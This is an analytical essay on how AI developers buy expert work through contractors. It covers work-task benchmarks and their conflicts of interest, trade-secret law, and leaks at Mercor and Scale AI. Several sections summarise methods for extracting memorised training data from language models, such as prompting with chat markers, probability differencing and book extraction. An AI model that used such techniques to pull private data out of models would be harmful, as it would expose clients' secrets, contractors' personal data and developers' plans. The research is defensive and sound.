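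The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The next table compares these results with those from other tests that have scores from both their launch and 2026. APEX-1 had only 200 tasks at launch, so its two scores aren't strictly comparable.

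| Benchmark | Who or what grades | Best score at launch | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (wins or ties) | Professionals, at launch | 47.6% (September 2025) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| APEX-1 | A model, using experts' rubrics | 64.2% (September 2025) | 81.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| APEX-Agents | A model, using experts' rubrics | 24.0% (January 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

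APEX-Agents went from very hard to nearly solved in ten months. Its makers will soon need new tasks to distinguish the best models, which means more business for Mercor and the experts who write the tasks.

### XpertBench and OfficeTown

XpertBench and OfficeTown both used models to do some of the experts' work. For XpertBench, professionals wrote requests and reference answers, and a model drafted a rubric from each pair. Experts then rewrote the rubric, weighted each criterion from 1 to 10 and had a colleague in the same field check it. The benchmark has 1,346 tasks, most with 15 to 40 criteria. A model grades the answers after seeing expert-graded examples.

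The best of the 12 models in the first test scored about 66%, and the average was around 55%. Scores differed widely between fields. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance and 42.8% in science and engineering.

ByteDance's researchers deliberately kept tasks that current models did poorly on and removed those whose answers depended on taste. Keeping difficult tasks is sensible for a test that has to last, but it lowers the first scores. Models failed some of those tasks by chance, so a later model of the same ability would do slightly better on them. Removing questions of taste leaves out part of what clients pay professionals for, such as a banker's judgment of whether a memo is too blunt for a nervous chief executive.

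Models did most of the writing for OfficeTown, the benchmark that Microsoft researchers drew from simulated companies. A model drafted the rubrics, and 71 experts then reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with more than 32,000 criteria. They recommended changing or removing 3,842 of the criteria, roughly one in eight. Wei and colleagues kept 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. Experts had reviewed an earlier version of all but 12 of these tasks but didn't check the final wording. The tasks are also spread unevenly across fields, with 103 in design and only 13 in law.

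GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, came first. The grading may have been biased towards OpenAI models, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed less well with professionals about strong OpenAI models. But bias probably doesn't explain much of the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, passed only 33.5% of the tasks, far fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. It is more worrying that the researchers didn't test whether GPT-5.5 grades as experts would.

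The scoring rule also changes which model ranks higher in OfficeTown. Opus 5.5 met every required criterion on 50.7% of tasks, compared with 39.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but Terra earned 76.1% of the available points, compared with 67.5% for Opus. Opus is the better choice for a company that can't check everything, though Terra might be better if staff will finish the work anyway.

### Work that no benchmark covers

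In Mercor's map of US occupations, benchmark coverage is even lower for individual tasks than for whole occupations. The 923 occupations comprise 18,797 tasks, and the 29 benchmarks have at least five prompts for only 924 of them (about 5%). Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Benchmarks best cover the occupations with high total pay. There are plenty of tests of lawyers' computer work, for example, but hardly any for legal secretaries and court clerks, whose computer work AI could affect about as much. A vendor's customers have good reason to start with lawyers, because a model that does a lawyer's work is worth more. But a government that wanted to know which jobs AI could soon do would learn little from these benchmarks about the clerks, who may have fewer savings and less choice of other work.

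Some of Mercor's choices enlarge the gaps it reports, and it has an interest in large gaps because it sells benchmarks. It left out tests that the best models had nearly solved, and limited the number of tests from any one group of occupations. It omitted other companies' private tests but counted its own. It also used a model to match each prompt to tasks. Mercor discloses all this and calls the results provisional. The 90% is probably too high, but even a complete list of tests would leave large gaps, because much of the uncovered work is physical or happens in conversation, and it is harder for an expert to write a task about calming a tenant than one about drafting a lease.

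Counting a task as covered once it has five prompts is also a low standard. If a model succeeds on four of the five, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

### Vendors and developers with a stake in the results

Mercor presents supplying experts to AI labs and measuring models as two parts of the same business. Its leaderboard page advertises more than 50,000 finished tasks that developers can license and train on. Mercor therefore has reasons to make tests that models do badly on at first, so that developers want more data, and that its customers' models do better on later.

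A developer that bought such data could benefit without seeing any of the test questions. If the same bankers wrote the training data and the test, the developer's model would learn their habits, such as always asking for a comparison with three similar companies, and its score would rise faster than its ability to do other people's valuations. Training on similar work helps even when someone else supplies it. Wei and colleagues raised a small model's score on APEX-Agents from 9.4% to 19.4% with data from their simulated offices. A rising APEX score therefore doesn't suggest that Mercor has done anything wrong, but it is only weak evidence that Mercor's data makes models better at real work.

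Mercor can reply that tests of banking work have to be written by bankers, and that it would lose customers if nobody trusted its tests. Artificial Analysis also runs APEX-Agents independently, which guards against misreported scores but not against tasks that resemble the training data. Mercor could address this second problem by having different experts write the tests and the training data, and by publishing how its customers' models score on tests from unrelated organisations.

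The other conflict arises when a developer pays for a test and then gets to see it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, and existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Several mathematicians had contributed without knowing about OpenAI's role, and critics asked whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers.

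Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, replied in January 2025 that the organisation should have been more open with its contributors. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see, to check for a difference in scores.

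The reply answers the accusation of cheating better than the complaint about unequal access. A developer that keeps its promise not to train on a test can still use it to choose between versions of a model, or to decide which kinds of mathematics to buy more training problems for. Fifty problems are also too few to reveal a small advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of them, chance alone can shift its score by 12 points in either direction. Epoch later scored the public release of o3 at only about 10%, but that was a different version of the model, and Epoch had also changed the problem set.

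OpenAI's models can now undoubtedly do this kind of mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in December 2024, when people were using the earlier result to decide what to expect from AI, nobody outside the two organisations could judge how far to trust it.

OpenAI is in a similar position with GDPval, since it paid for the test and holds the 1,100 private tasks. A competitor's model scored highest in the first published results, which is evidence of the researchers' honesty. ByteDance likewise reported that Claude and GPT models did best on its test. Each developer's later models could still benefit from its access to the tasks. A separate organisation that held the tasks and ran every model on them would largely solve this problem, and the developer could still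 pay for it.

### High scores and real jobs

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded from GDPval any tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Those exclusions cover most of the banker's work in the week before she starts her spreadsheet. A model that matches or beats a professional in 84.9% of GDPval's comparisons therefore can't necessarily do 84.9% of the professional's job.

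The requests are also very complete. In one public task, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The request lists each musician's equipment, where it goes, and the direction in which to number the speakers. A real technician would probably have had to collect these details from five musicians and found some missing.

Professionals nevertheless rated 89% of the tasks as specified about as clearly as requests are in real life. This reasonably supports treating the tasks as samples of delegated work, which often comes with instructions, though somebody has to write them. To test how much the instructions help, the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Newer models may do better, but OpenAI hasn't published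 a repeat of the experiment.

Even a perfectly specified task leaves somebody to check the result. On the public tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to check a model's. Suppose a professional has the model try once and does the work herself if the result isn't good enough. With a success rate of w, each task takes her:

expected minutes = 109 + (1 − w) × 404

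At GPT-5's 39%, this comes to 355 minutes, only about 12% less than working without the model. At 84.9%, it comes to 170 minutes, which makes her about 2.4 times as fast. That is a large gain, but far smaller than the model's own speed suggests, since GPT-5 finished the work 90 times as fast as a person. The calculation also assumes that she notices every bad result, and a single catastrophic valuation that she missed could cost a bank more than the model saved it all year. When other professionals examined work on which GPT-5 had lost to an expert, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

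The same model can also score very differently on different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on GDPval's public tasks by Mercor's method but about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, even though the Index's freelance projects also come with fairly complete briefs. Those projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, and more of them involve video or 3D design. A bank deciding whether to use Opus for valuations shouldn't rely on either score. The bank would learn more by testing the model on twenty of the bank's old deals and having its bankers compare the results with what they wrote at the time.

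Some newer tests include more of the work that happens before a task is clear. Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four simulated business projects that each last several weeks, with thousands of emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts to search. A model can also declare a task impossible, as some real requests are. It can't ask anyone a question, whereas a banker who found two versions of the accounts would probably phone the client.

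## What counts as proprietary data, and what contracting keeps out

The banker invents a packaging manufacturer so that no real company's accounts reach a model. The second premise of the case for contracting is that a developer then gets her skill without anything her old bank and its clients want to keep private. Whether that is true depends on which parts of her knowledge are private and how information can escape after a developer trains on it.

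### What belongs to whom

The real valuation behind her task contained the manufacturer's accounts, which were confidential client information. The bank had them only for the deal, so it couldn't simply sell them to an AI developer. The emails in the file also held personal data (information about identifiable people), such as a finance director's phone number or a remark about her illness. Deleting these details protects the finance director, but it doesn't give the bank a right to share the rest of the file.

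The bank's own methods may be trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has a similar test, based on whether people who normally deal with such information generally know it. Discounting a forecast fails both tests, since finance textbooks explain it. A table of adjustments to the discount rate that the bank worked out from twenty years of its own deals could pass if the bank restricts who sees it.

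The banker's general skill isn't proprietary. Massachusetts courts have let departing employees keep using their general skill since at least 1912, even if they acquired it on the job, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Distinguishing Employees' General Skill or Knowledge from Protectable Trade Secrets*. The EU directive gives employers no ground for restricting employees' use of experience and skills "honestly acquired in the normal course of their ...". Even CalChamber's *Trade Secrets*, a guide for Californian employers, says former staff may use what they learned and approach some of the same clients, as long as they use no trade secrets.

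But she doesn't own everything she remembers. Some courts have treated memorised secrets much like copied ones, although a New York court remarked in 1911 that it couldn't make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory". In Ohio, a pension analyst called Martin left Al Minor & Associates to start a competing business and won 15 of the firm's clients using information he had memorised. He had to pay nearly $26,000, even though he had signed no agreement not to compete, according to Employer Law Report's *A Case of Mind Control* (2008). The Ohio Supreme Court ruled in *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin* that a memorised client list can be a trade secret. It didn't consider whether the same information was available on the internet, because Martin hadn't raised that point when he asked the court to take the case.

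Murphy (2023), in *Can't Get It Out of My Head*, objects that courts in such cases focus on whether the information is a secret and neglect whether the employee did anything wrong. The federal statute generally requires that a person knew, or had reason to know, that the secret was obtained by improper means or came from someone with a duty to protect it. Murphy would therefore hold a worker liable for deliberately memorising a formula before she leaves, but not for using one she honestly believes she thought of herself. This seems fair, and it fits the statute's wording. But Murphy also finds that courts apply the requirement inconsistently and sometimes ignore it, so a banker would be unwise to rely on it.

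### How information escapes after training

The simplest way for training data to leak is for someone with access to copy it. Meta's exposed databases of employee recordings created that risk before anyone had shown that a model learned from them. A model trained on files from several departments may also let any employee who uses it get restricted information from other departments, according to *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025).

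A model can also memorise text. Training makes the model more likely to produce the examples it was trained on, and for some examples the effect is strong enough that the model reproduces them exactly or almost exactly. Researchers call it extraction when someone recovers this text by prompting the model, which doesn't require breaking into the developer's computers.

A model can learn a company's method without copying any of its text. Suppose a bank always adds two points to the discount rate when one customer buys more than 30% of a manufacturer's output. A banker who used to work there puts this rule in a rubric, and training rewards the model for following it. A rival bank could later give the model its own client's accounts and get a valuation that includes the two points. A search of the model's output for text from the first bank's documents would find no match. One criterion among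 many thousands probably has little effect, but the effect could grow if a vendor recruits forty people from the same bank.

### What researchers have extracted

The most relevant experiment is in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025), because it tested whether examples could be recovered from post-training, the stage where developers use most expert work. The researchers used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public and includes 939,000 examples for the model to imitate. They gave the model only the opening marker that precedes a user's message, let it continue, and repeated this a million times. They then looked for the closest match to each result in the training data.

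Estimates of how much the model had memorised depended on the measure of similarity. Comparing spelling across 100,000 samples, hardly any reached the usual threshold of 90%. Comparing meaning with a second model found at least ten times as many matches. In one case, OLMo reproduced a multiple-choice algebra question with its answer and explanation, but gave different incorrect options. This output scored 0.70 for spelling and 0.99 for meaning.

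The two measures suit different kinds of proprietary data. A sample with the right structure and the wrong numbers is useless to someone who wants a manufacturer's accounts, but it might be enough to reveal the bank's method. The experiment is therefore more worrying for owners of methods than for clients, although its data consisted of mathematics, reasoning and general instructions rather than business records.

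It is also worrying for developers who have paid for tasks. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one they had trained on the original data.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
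| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

A competitor could apparently get much of the benefit of the data without paying anyone to write it. Gemini 2.5, a stronger model, filtered and processed the extracted examples, which may explain part of the result. The technique also works only if the user controls the hidden markers around a message, as users of open models do. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic add the markers themselves.

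Models trained with reinforcement learning can also memorise training data, although in theory they should do so less, because this method rewards good results and not repeating a text. When the researchers took 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way on mathematics, they again found some training questions word for word. Training had raised the chance of some questions appearing in a given sample from about one in 100 billion to about one in 100,000.

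Other work suggests that the answers are safer. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) placed 64 mathematics problems among 640 training prompts and tested how well various methods could tell them from 64 problems the model hadn't seen. Reinforcement learning left much fainter traces than imitation, which the paper attributes to a reward that never refers to the text of the reference answer. Still, *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) could often detect whether a particular prompt had been used in training, especially if the model was still learning from it. Both papers test whether an example was in the training data, which is easier than recovering its contents. Faint traces are good for confidentiality, but they would also make it harder for a bank to prove that somebody had trained a model on its documents.

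In reinforcement learning on the banker's task, the model sees her request and the invented accounts, while only the grader sees the rubric, so the text most likely to leak is the part she made up. Her reference memo is more exposed if the developer also trains the model to imitate it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, recovered parts of such examples by comparing the fine-tuned model's word probabilities with those of a base model, which has had only the first, general stage of training. The attacker must already know some of the request or the answer, and in their tests knew between a quarter and three quarters of it. A stranger would seldom know that much about the banker's task, but her former colleagues might if she based it on a deal they remember.

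The largest extractions from commercial models were of published books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments with other books yielded 10% or less. Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the internet, so these figures are weak evidence of how much could be extracted from a memo used in one training run.

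### Harmless training can expose older data

Training a model on tasks that contain no private information doesn't remove the private information it learned earlier, and may make that information easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with emails from Enron, the failed energy company, which American regulators published during their investigation. They picked 200 employees whose email addresses didn't follow an obvious pattern and asked three models for the addresses. They then trained the models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses, such as a celebrity's birthday, and asked again.

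DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 31 of the 200 addresses before this training and 74 after it. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, went from one to ten. The researchers also asked about 100 invented employees and never got the invented addresses, so the models weren't just guessing more freely. DeepSeek refused as often as before, and the researchers saw no loss of general ability, so a developer could easily miss the change in its usual checks before a release.

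The experiment covers only one kind of personal data from one company. It is still relevant to Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' emails, because whoever removes the personal information from them will presumably miss some. If a model memorised what was left, later training on contractors' tasks might make that information easier to extract, even if the tasks themselves contained no personal information.

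Invented material may carry less of this risk than real facts do. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), training models on novels by Haruki Murakami or Virginia Woolf led them to reproduce long passages by other authors, while training on synthetic stories had little effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) emphasises that these passages came from the models' earlier training, not from the novels. If new training data brings out memorised text because it resembles earlier training data, a task about a fictional packaging company is safer than one about a listed company. Nobody seems to have tested this with professional tasks.

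### Foody's argument for going to the workers

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, defends contracting by arguing that companies won't share data that could automate their business, that their former employees know how the work is done, and that those people are entitled to sell what they know.

In the interview that Zeff reported, Foody gave Goldman Sachs as an example of a reluctant company. He offered a broader explanation in October 2025 on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Cowen asked why even non-profit economics journals don't hand over their referees' reports. Foody suggested that few people outside the industry understand why AI labs need such material, and that many fear for their jobs.

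A bank could fairly object that this leaves out its duties to clients. It may refuse to sell its archive because the accounts in it belong to other people, which would be a good reason even if AI posed no threat to its business. The bank might add that its refusal doesn't entitle the buyer to get the archive from a former employee. Foody can answer that Mercor is buying the former employee's skill rather than the archive. Trade-secret law doesn't protect a bank from skilled competitors, so its wish to avoid automation is a commercial interest with little legal force on its own.

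The claim that former employees know the work is the easiest to defend. For Mercor's APEX benchmark, Foody said, the company asked hundreds of experts how they divide their time among activities such as research, analysis and meetings. People who had worked at consultancies such as McKinsey, Bain and BCG then wrote tasks and rubrics for each activity. An employer might object that these people know only their own part of the business, as it was when they left. Those gaps could lower the quality of the data, but they would probably not bother a consultancy worried about automation.

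Foody also said that in many areas of law the right approach "is not written down or codified" and exists mainly in experts' heads. This is a good reason to pay lawyers, but it makes general skill harder to distinguish from trade secrets. An unwritten rule that lawyers at fifty firms follow is part of the profession's general skill, but one used at only one firm might be a trade secret, and a lawyer who has worked nowhere else may be unable to tell.

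Foody's last step, that workers own what they know, is therefore only partly right in law. Employers accept that workers take their skills with them, but object if they disclose secrets they remember or break promises they made. About 57% of American workers definitely or probably have nondisclosure agreements, according to a study that Murphy cites. The share is presumably higher among bankers and consultants. These agreements can cover information that isn't a trade secret, so an employer can sue for breach of contract even without a trade-secret claim, though Murphy notes that employers prefer trade-secret claims when they can make them.

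The vendor and the developer can be liable too. Under the U.S. Code, misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy, and using a secret that you had reason to know came from a person who owed its owner such a duty. A vendor that advertises for former employees of particular banks has more reason to suspect a breach than one that advertises for people who can value companies. Recruiting from a competitor is lawful and ordinary, but the vendor would need to give experts clear instructions about what not to write down, and have a way to notice when they ignore them.

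### A template, a pricing rule and a founder's code

Suppose the banker rebuilds her old employer's valuation template from memory. Most of it is probably standard, such as the sheets for the forecast, the discount rate and similar companies, and she can use those parts freely. The problem is the table of adjustments that the bank derived from its past deals. Retyping it doesn't make it hers, because the federal definition covers information regardless of how it is stored. She also couldn't use Murphy's defence, because she knows where the table came from. She could build a new table from published deals, but that would take longer and the result might be less accurate, which is more or less why the bank's table is valuable.

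Suppose a machinery company charges 12% more for a part if the customer's factory would have to stop without it, and only ten people at the company know this. The rule can still be a trade secret if the company takes reasonable measures to protect it. One of the ten leaves and writes a task about an invented manufacturer with invented customers, and the rubric awards ten points for adding 12%. The task leaves out every other fact about the real company but still reveals the pricing rule, which the company most wanted to keep secret.

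The law allows others to arrive at the rule independently, so a competitor can work it out from the company's quotes, and an expert who has never worked there can think of it. But if a model used by thousands of businesses learned the rule from the former employee's task, the rule might soon be too widely known to count as a secret. The company could sue her and perhaps the vendor, but probably not a business that used the model and had no reason to know where the rule came from.

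The third case involves a founder who licenses a startup's code to a developer, as Mercor hoped Warmly's founder would. The code may well contain many trade secrets, but using a secret with its owner's consent isn't misappropriation. The owner is usually the company, so the founder needs authority to act for it. He also can't consent on behalf of a customer whose records someone copied into a test file, or a freelancer who kept the rights to her part of the program. With all the necessary consents, the developer can properly train a model on proprietary data. A developer can therefore respect the owner's rights either by keeping such data out or by buying permission. Contracting appeals to developers partly because it seems to need no permission, which is true for the standard parts of the banker's template but not for the machinery company's 12%.

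### What invented tasks protect

Invented tasks protect clients well. If the banker makes up a manufacturer's accounts, a dishonest employee who copies her task, or anyone who extracts it from the model, gets only fictional figures. This protects the client only if she has also changed the real company's ratios. Personal data is also easy to leave out, because the people in the task can be invented too. These protections fail if an expert uploads an old file to save time, so they depend on every contractor following the rules.

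Methods get much less protection, and in one respect contracting is riskier for them than recording. A screen recording shows the machinery company's salesman typing a price, and a developer would need many such prices to work out the 12%. The former employee writes the rule in one sentence of a rubric and attaches a reward to it. Reviewers, the vendor's staff and the developer's researchers can all read the rule, and they may not realise that it belonged to anyone. Precision and explicit reasons make a rubric good for training, but they also make it an efficient way to pass on a trade secret.

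A vendor could reduce this risk by giving the same invented case to experts from different employers and having each write criteria without seeing the others'. Criteria that several experts include probably reflect general skill. If only one expert includes a criterion, the vendor should ask where she learned it instead of removing it automatically, because she may just have had a good idea, and removing every unusual criterion would make the tasks duller and less useful. At $90 an hour, a second banker who spends two hours writing criteria adds $180 to the labour cost of a task, much less than a lawsuit would cost.

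## How confidential material still leaks through contractors

Inventing a manufacturer protects the bank's client only if the developer accepts invented material, and at least one developer has asked for real files. Contracting also creates new confidential material, such as copies of the contractors' passports and the developer's instructions to them. It therefore changes whose data could leak, and in some cases that data belongs to the experts themselves.

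### Old employers' files

In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work from their past and current jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors had to supply the actual documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images or code, along with the request that had prompted the work, such as a message from a manager. OpenAI preferred work that had taken hours or days. *OpenAI asks contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) reports that summaries were not acceptable.

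Contractors first had to remove or anonymise personal information, proprietary or confidential data, and "material nonpublic information", such as internal strategy or details of unreleased products. OpenAI pointed them to "Superstar Scrubbing", a tool based on ChatGPT, for help.

Following both sets of instructions is hard. If the banker still has her real memo on the packaging manufacturer, she would have to remove the accounts, the price, the buyer's reasons and the bank's table of adjustments, which would leave some headings and a textbook formula. She could replace these details with invented ones, but then she might as well have written a new memo. The request makes more sense for work with few secrets in it, such as a teacher's worksheets. Even then, an employer usually owns the copyright in what its staff write for their jobs, so the contractor may have no right to hand over the file.

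Legal experts, including the intellectual-property lawyer Evan Brown, warned that OpenAI was relying heavily on each contractor's judgement of what is confidential. They also expected scrubbing to miss information in code and structured data. For example, a spreadsheet can contain hidden sheets, its author's name and links to the employer's other files. If a former employer sued over trade secrets, a developer that had asked for files from people's jobs would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a breach of confidentiality.

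OpenAI did tell contractors to remove secrets, and that the purpose was to measure how well models do such work. A model can't memorise a file that developers use only for testing, so the remaining risk would come from the people who read the file and the servers that store it. However, Outlook Business describes the files as training material as well, and it is unclear what contractual safeguards or audits OpenAI and Handshake had in place. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Storyboard18. It isn't publicly known how many people uploaded files or whether any secrets got through.

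### Developers' plans and contractors' identities

A large vendor holds the secrets of several competing developers and personal records of everyone who works for it. Mercor lost control of some of this material in spring 2026, after an attack that began with other companies' software.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how the breach happened. The hacking group TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, which gave them the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. On 27 March the hackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which sent passwords, access keys and cloud credentials from any computer that ran them to the hackers' server. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but at its usual rate of 97 million downloads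 a month, LiteLLM would be downloaded about 90,000 times in that period, though many of those downloads might be of older versions. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, they took about four terabytes from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The three-terabyte figure is plausible, since it would be about 75 megabytes per person, enough for one 20-minute interview at low resolution. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility and put the data up for auction.

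Mercor collects these records when it recruits, before contractors have earned anything. A contractor can't change her face the way she can change a stolen password, and a thief with her documents and a video of her talking has much of what he needs to pass another company's identity check.

The stolen data allegedly also included screenshots of workers' computers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Such screenshots could affect people who have never worked for Mercor. If a banker works for Mercor while still employed at a bank, and uses the same laptop for both jobs, Mercor's monitoring software could capture a bank client's accounts. The software would then have recorded the bank's work, which contracting is supposed to avoid. No one has reported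 such a case.

The developers were more worried about their methods. The Next Web reports that the breach may have revealed how they select data, how contractors label it and what they plan to train for. Even a few hundred rubrics from one project would show a competitor which skills a developer wants to improve and what it considers a good answer. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic declined to comment.

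The breach did little harm to Mercor's business. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, but still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. By November, investors valued Mercor at twice its valuation before the breach. Its remaining customers may have received private assurances about security. Or they may have decided that losing a few months of expert data would hurt them more than the leak had, in which case vendors have less reason to spend money on security than news coverage of the breach suggests.

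Contractors sued Mercor. Lisa Gill, from Hawaii, filed a class action on 1 April, and HR Dive counted at least four suits in the federal court for Northern California that month. The Wall Street Journal soon put the total at seven or more. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor of negligence, breach of an implied contract and unfair competition, among other things, and want it to pay the cost of preventing and recovering from identity theft, according to SC Media. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that a suit in Texas also names Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM, and Delve Technologies, which sells security compliance services. No court appears to have ruled on whether Mercor is liable.

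Beyond the breach, one of the Californian suits alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. The last allegation resembles the danger in OpenAI's request for old files, except that Mercor's clients might not know where the material came from. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

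Scale AI had exposed similar material a year earlier without being hacked. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises a Business Insider investigation, which found 85 project documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. They included at least seven confidential manuals for Google on how contractors should deal with the problems its chatbot Bard had with complex questions. Others covered Meta's standards for expressive speech and at least ten xAI projects, including one with 700 prompts for improving conversation. Spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses next to labels such as "cheating", and some named people Scale had banned by mistake.

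Contractors described the system as "incredibly janky", but it was probably convenient. When hundreds of people join and leave a project within weeks, an open link avoids the work of granting and removing access for each of them. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped its users from sharing documents publicly. There is no sign that anyone used the links to steal anything, but a competitor who read the Bard manuals would have left little trace.

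Some of Scale's customers had a different worry by then, because Meta had just bought its stake in Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead Meta's work on superintelligence. Ticong cites a Reuters report that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, though neither had confirmed it. Google's most likely motive was fear of revealing its plans to a competitor. Scale could have promised to keep Google's projects from Meta, but Google would have had no good way to check. Wang also couldn't forget what he knew about Scale's customers, so they were in much the same position as a bank whose valuation expert leaves for a rival. OpenAI's motive is less clear. It had been reducing its work with Scale for months, so the sale to Meta can't have been its original reason.

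### Users' conversations

Contractors also read what other people write. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. They rate the chatbot's replies for faults such as flattery or pretending to be human. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the job pays more than $50 an hour and that one reviewer found it "very rote". The reviewers don't check facts beyond obvious mistakes, so the work depends more on their judgement of tone than on professional knowledge.

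An expert who invents a user's question tends to write it clearly and include what the model needs. Real users ramble, leave things out and change the subject, so a developer that wants to know whether its chatbot flatters them has good reason to look at real conversations. But people use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend and tell it things they would never put in a test question. Some also use it at work. If a banker pastes the packaging manufacturer's accounts into ChatGPT under her personal login, a contractor could end up reading them, though neither her bank nor its client agreed to it.

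Contractors who review ChatGPT conversations don't see usernames, and OpenAI first removes personal information with a model named Privacy Filter. But they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows the user's earlier uses of ChatGPT and where they may live, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. A reviewer who reads about a rare illness and also learns the patient's home town and hobby may be able to identify the patient without a name.

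Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that month. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has tested these claims.

OpenAI's response to the original reporting suggests how it might defend itself. It acknowledged that sensitive details can get past its filter, but under its policy, a limited number of authorised staff and trusted service providers may access users' content to improve its models, subject to access controls and confidentiality requirements. Users can also opt out of having their conversations used for this purpose. When 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, OpenAI didn't answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the article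 appeared.

The dispute therefore probably depends on whether such a policy is enough for consent. A careful reader could work out that "service providers" might include human reviewers, but most users presumably never read the policy. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Other developers have been more explicit: Google's Gemini displays a line saying that humans review some saved chats, and Anthropic says it uses human review for people who have switched the setting on.

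European law may require more than American law. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, and depends on whether the company itself can identify them. Constantin infers that OpenAI had to tell European users about the reviewers from the start, even if no reviewer could tell who wrote a prompt. If that is right, better scrubbing would protect users from harm but wouldn't excuse OpenAI from informing them.

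### How well the safeguards work

Invented data protects clients better than employers' methods do, but it doesn't protect the contractor's passport or the developer's plans. It also can't replace real conversations or files when the developer wants to study exactly what people do, from records nobody has cleaned up.

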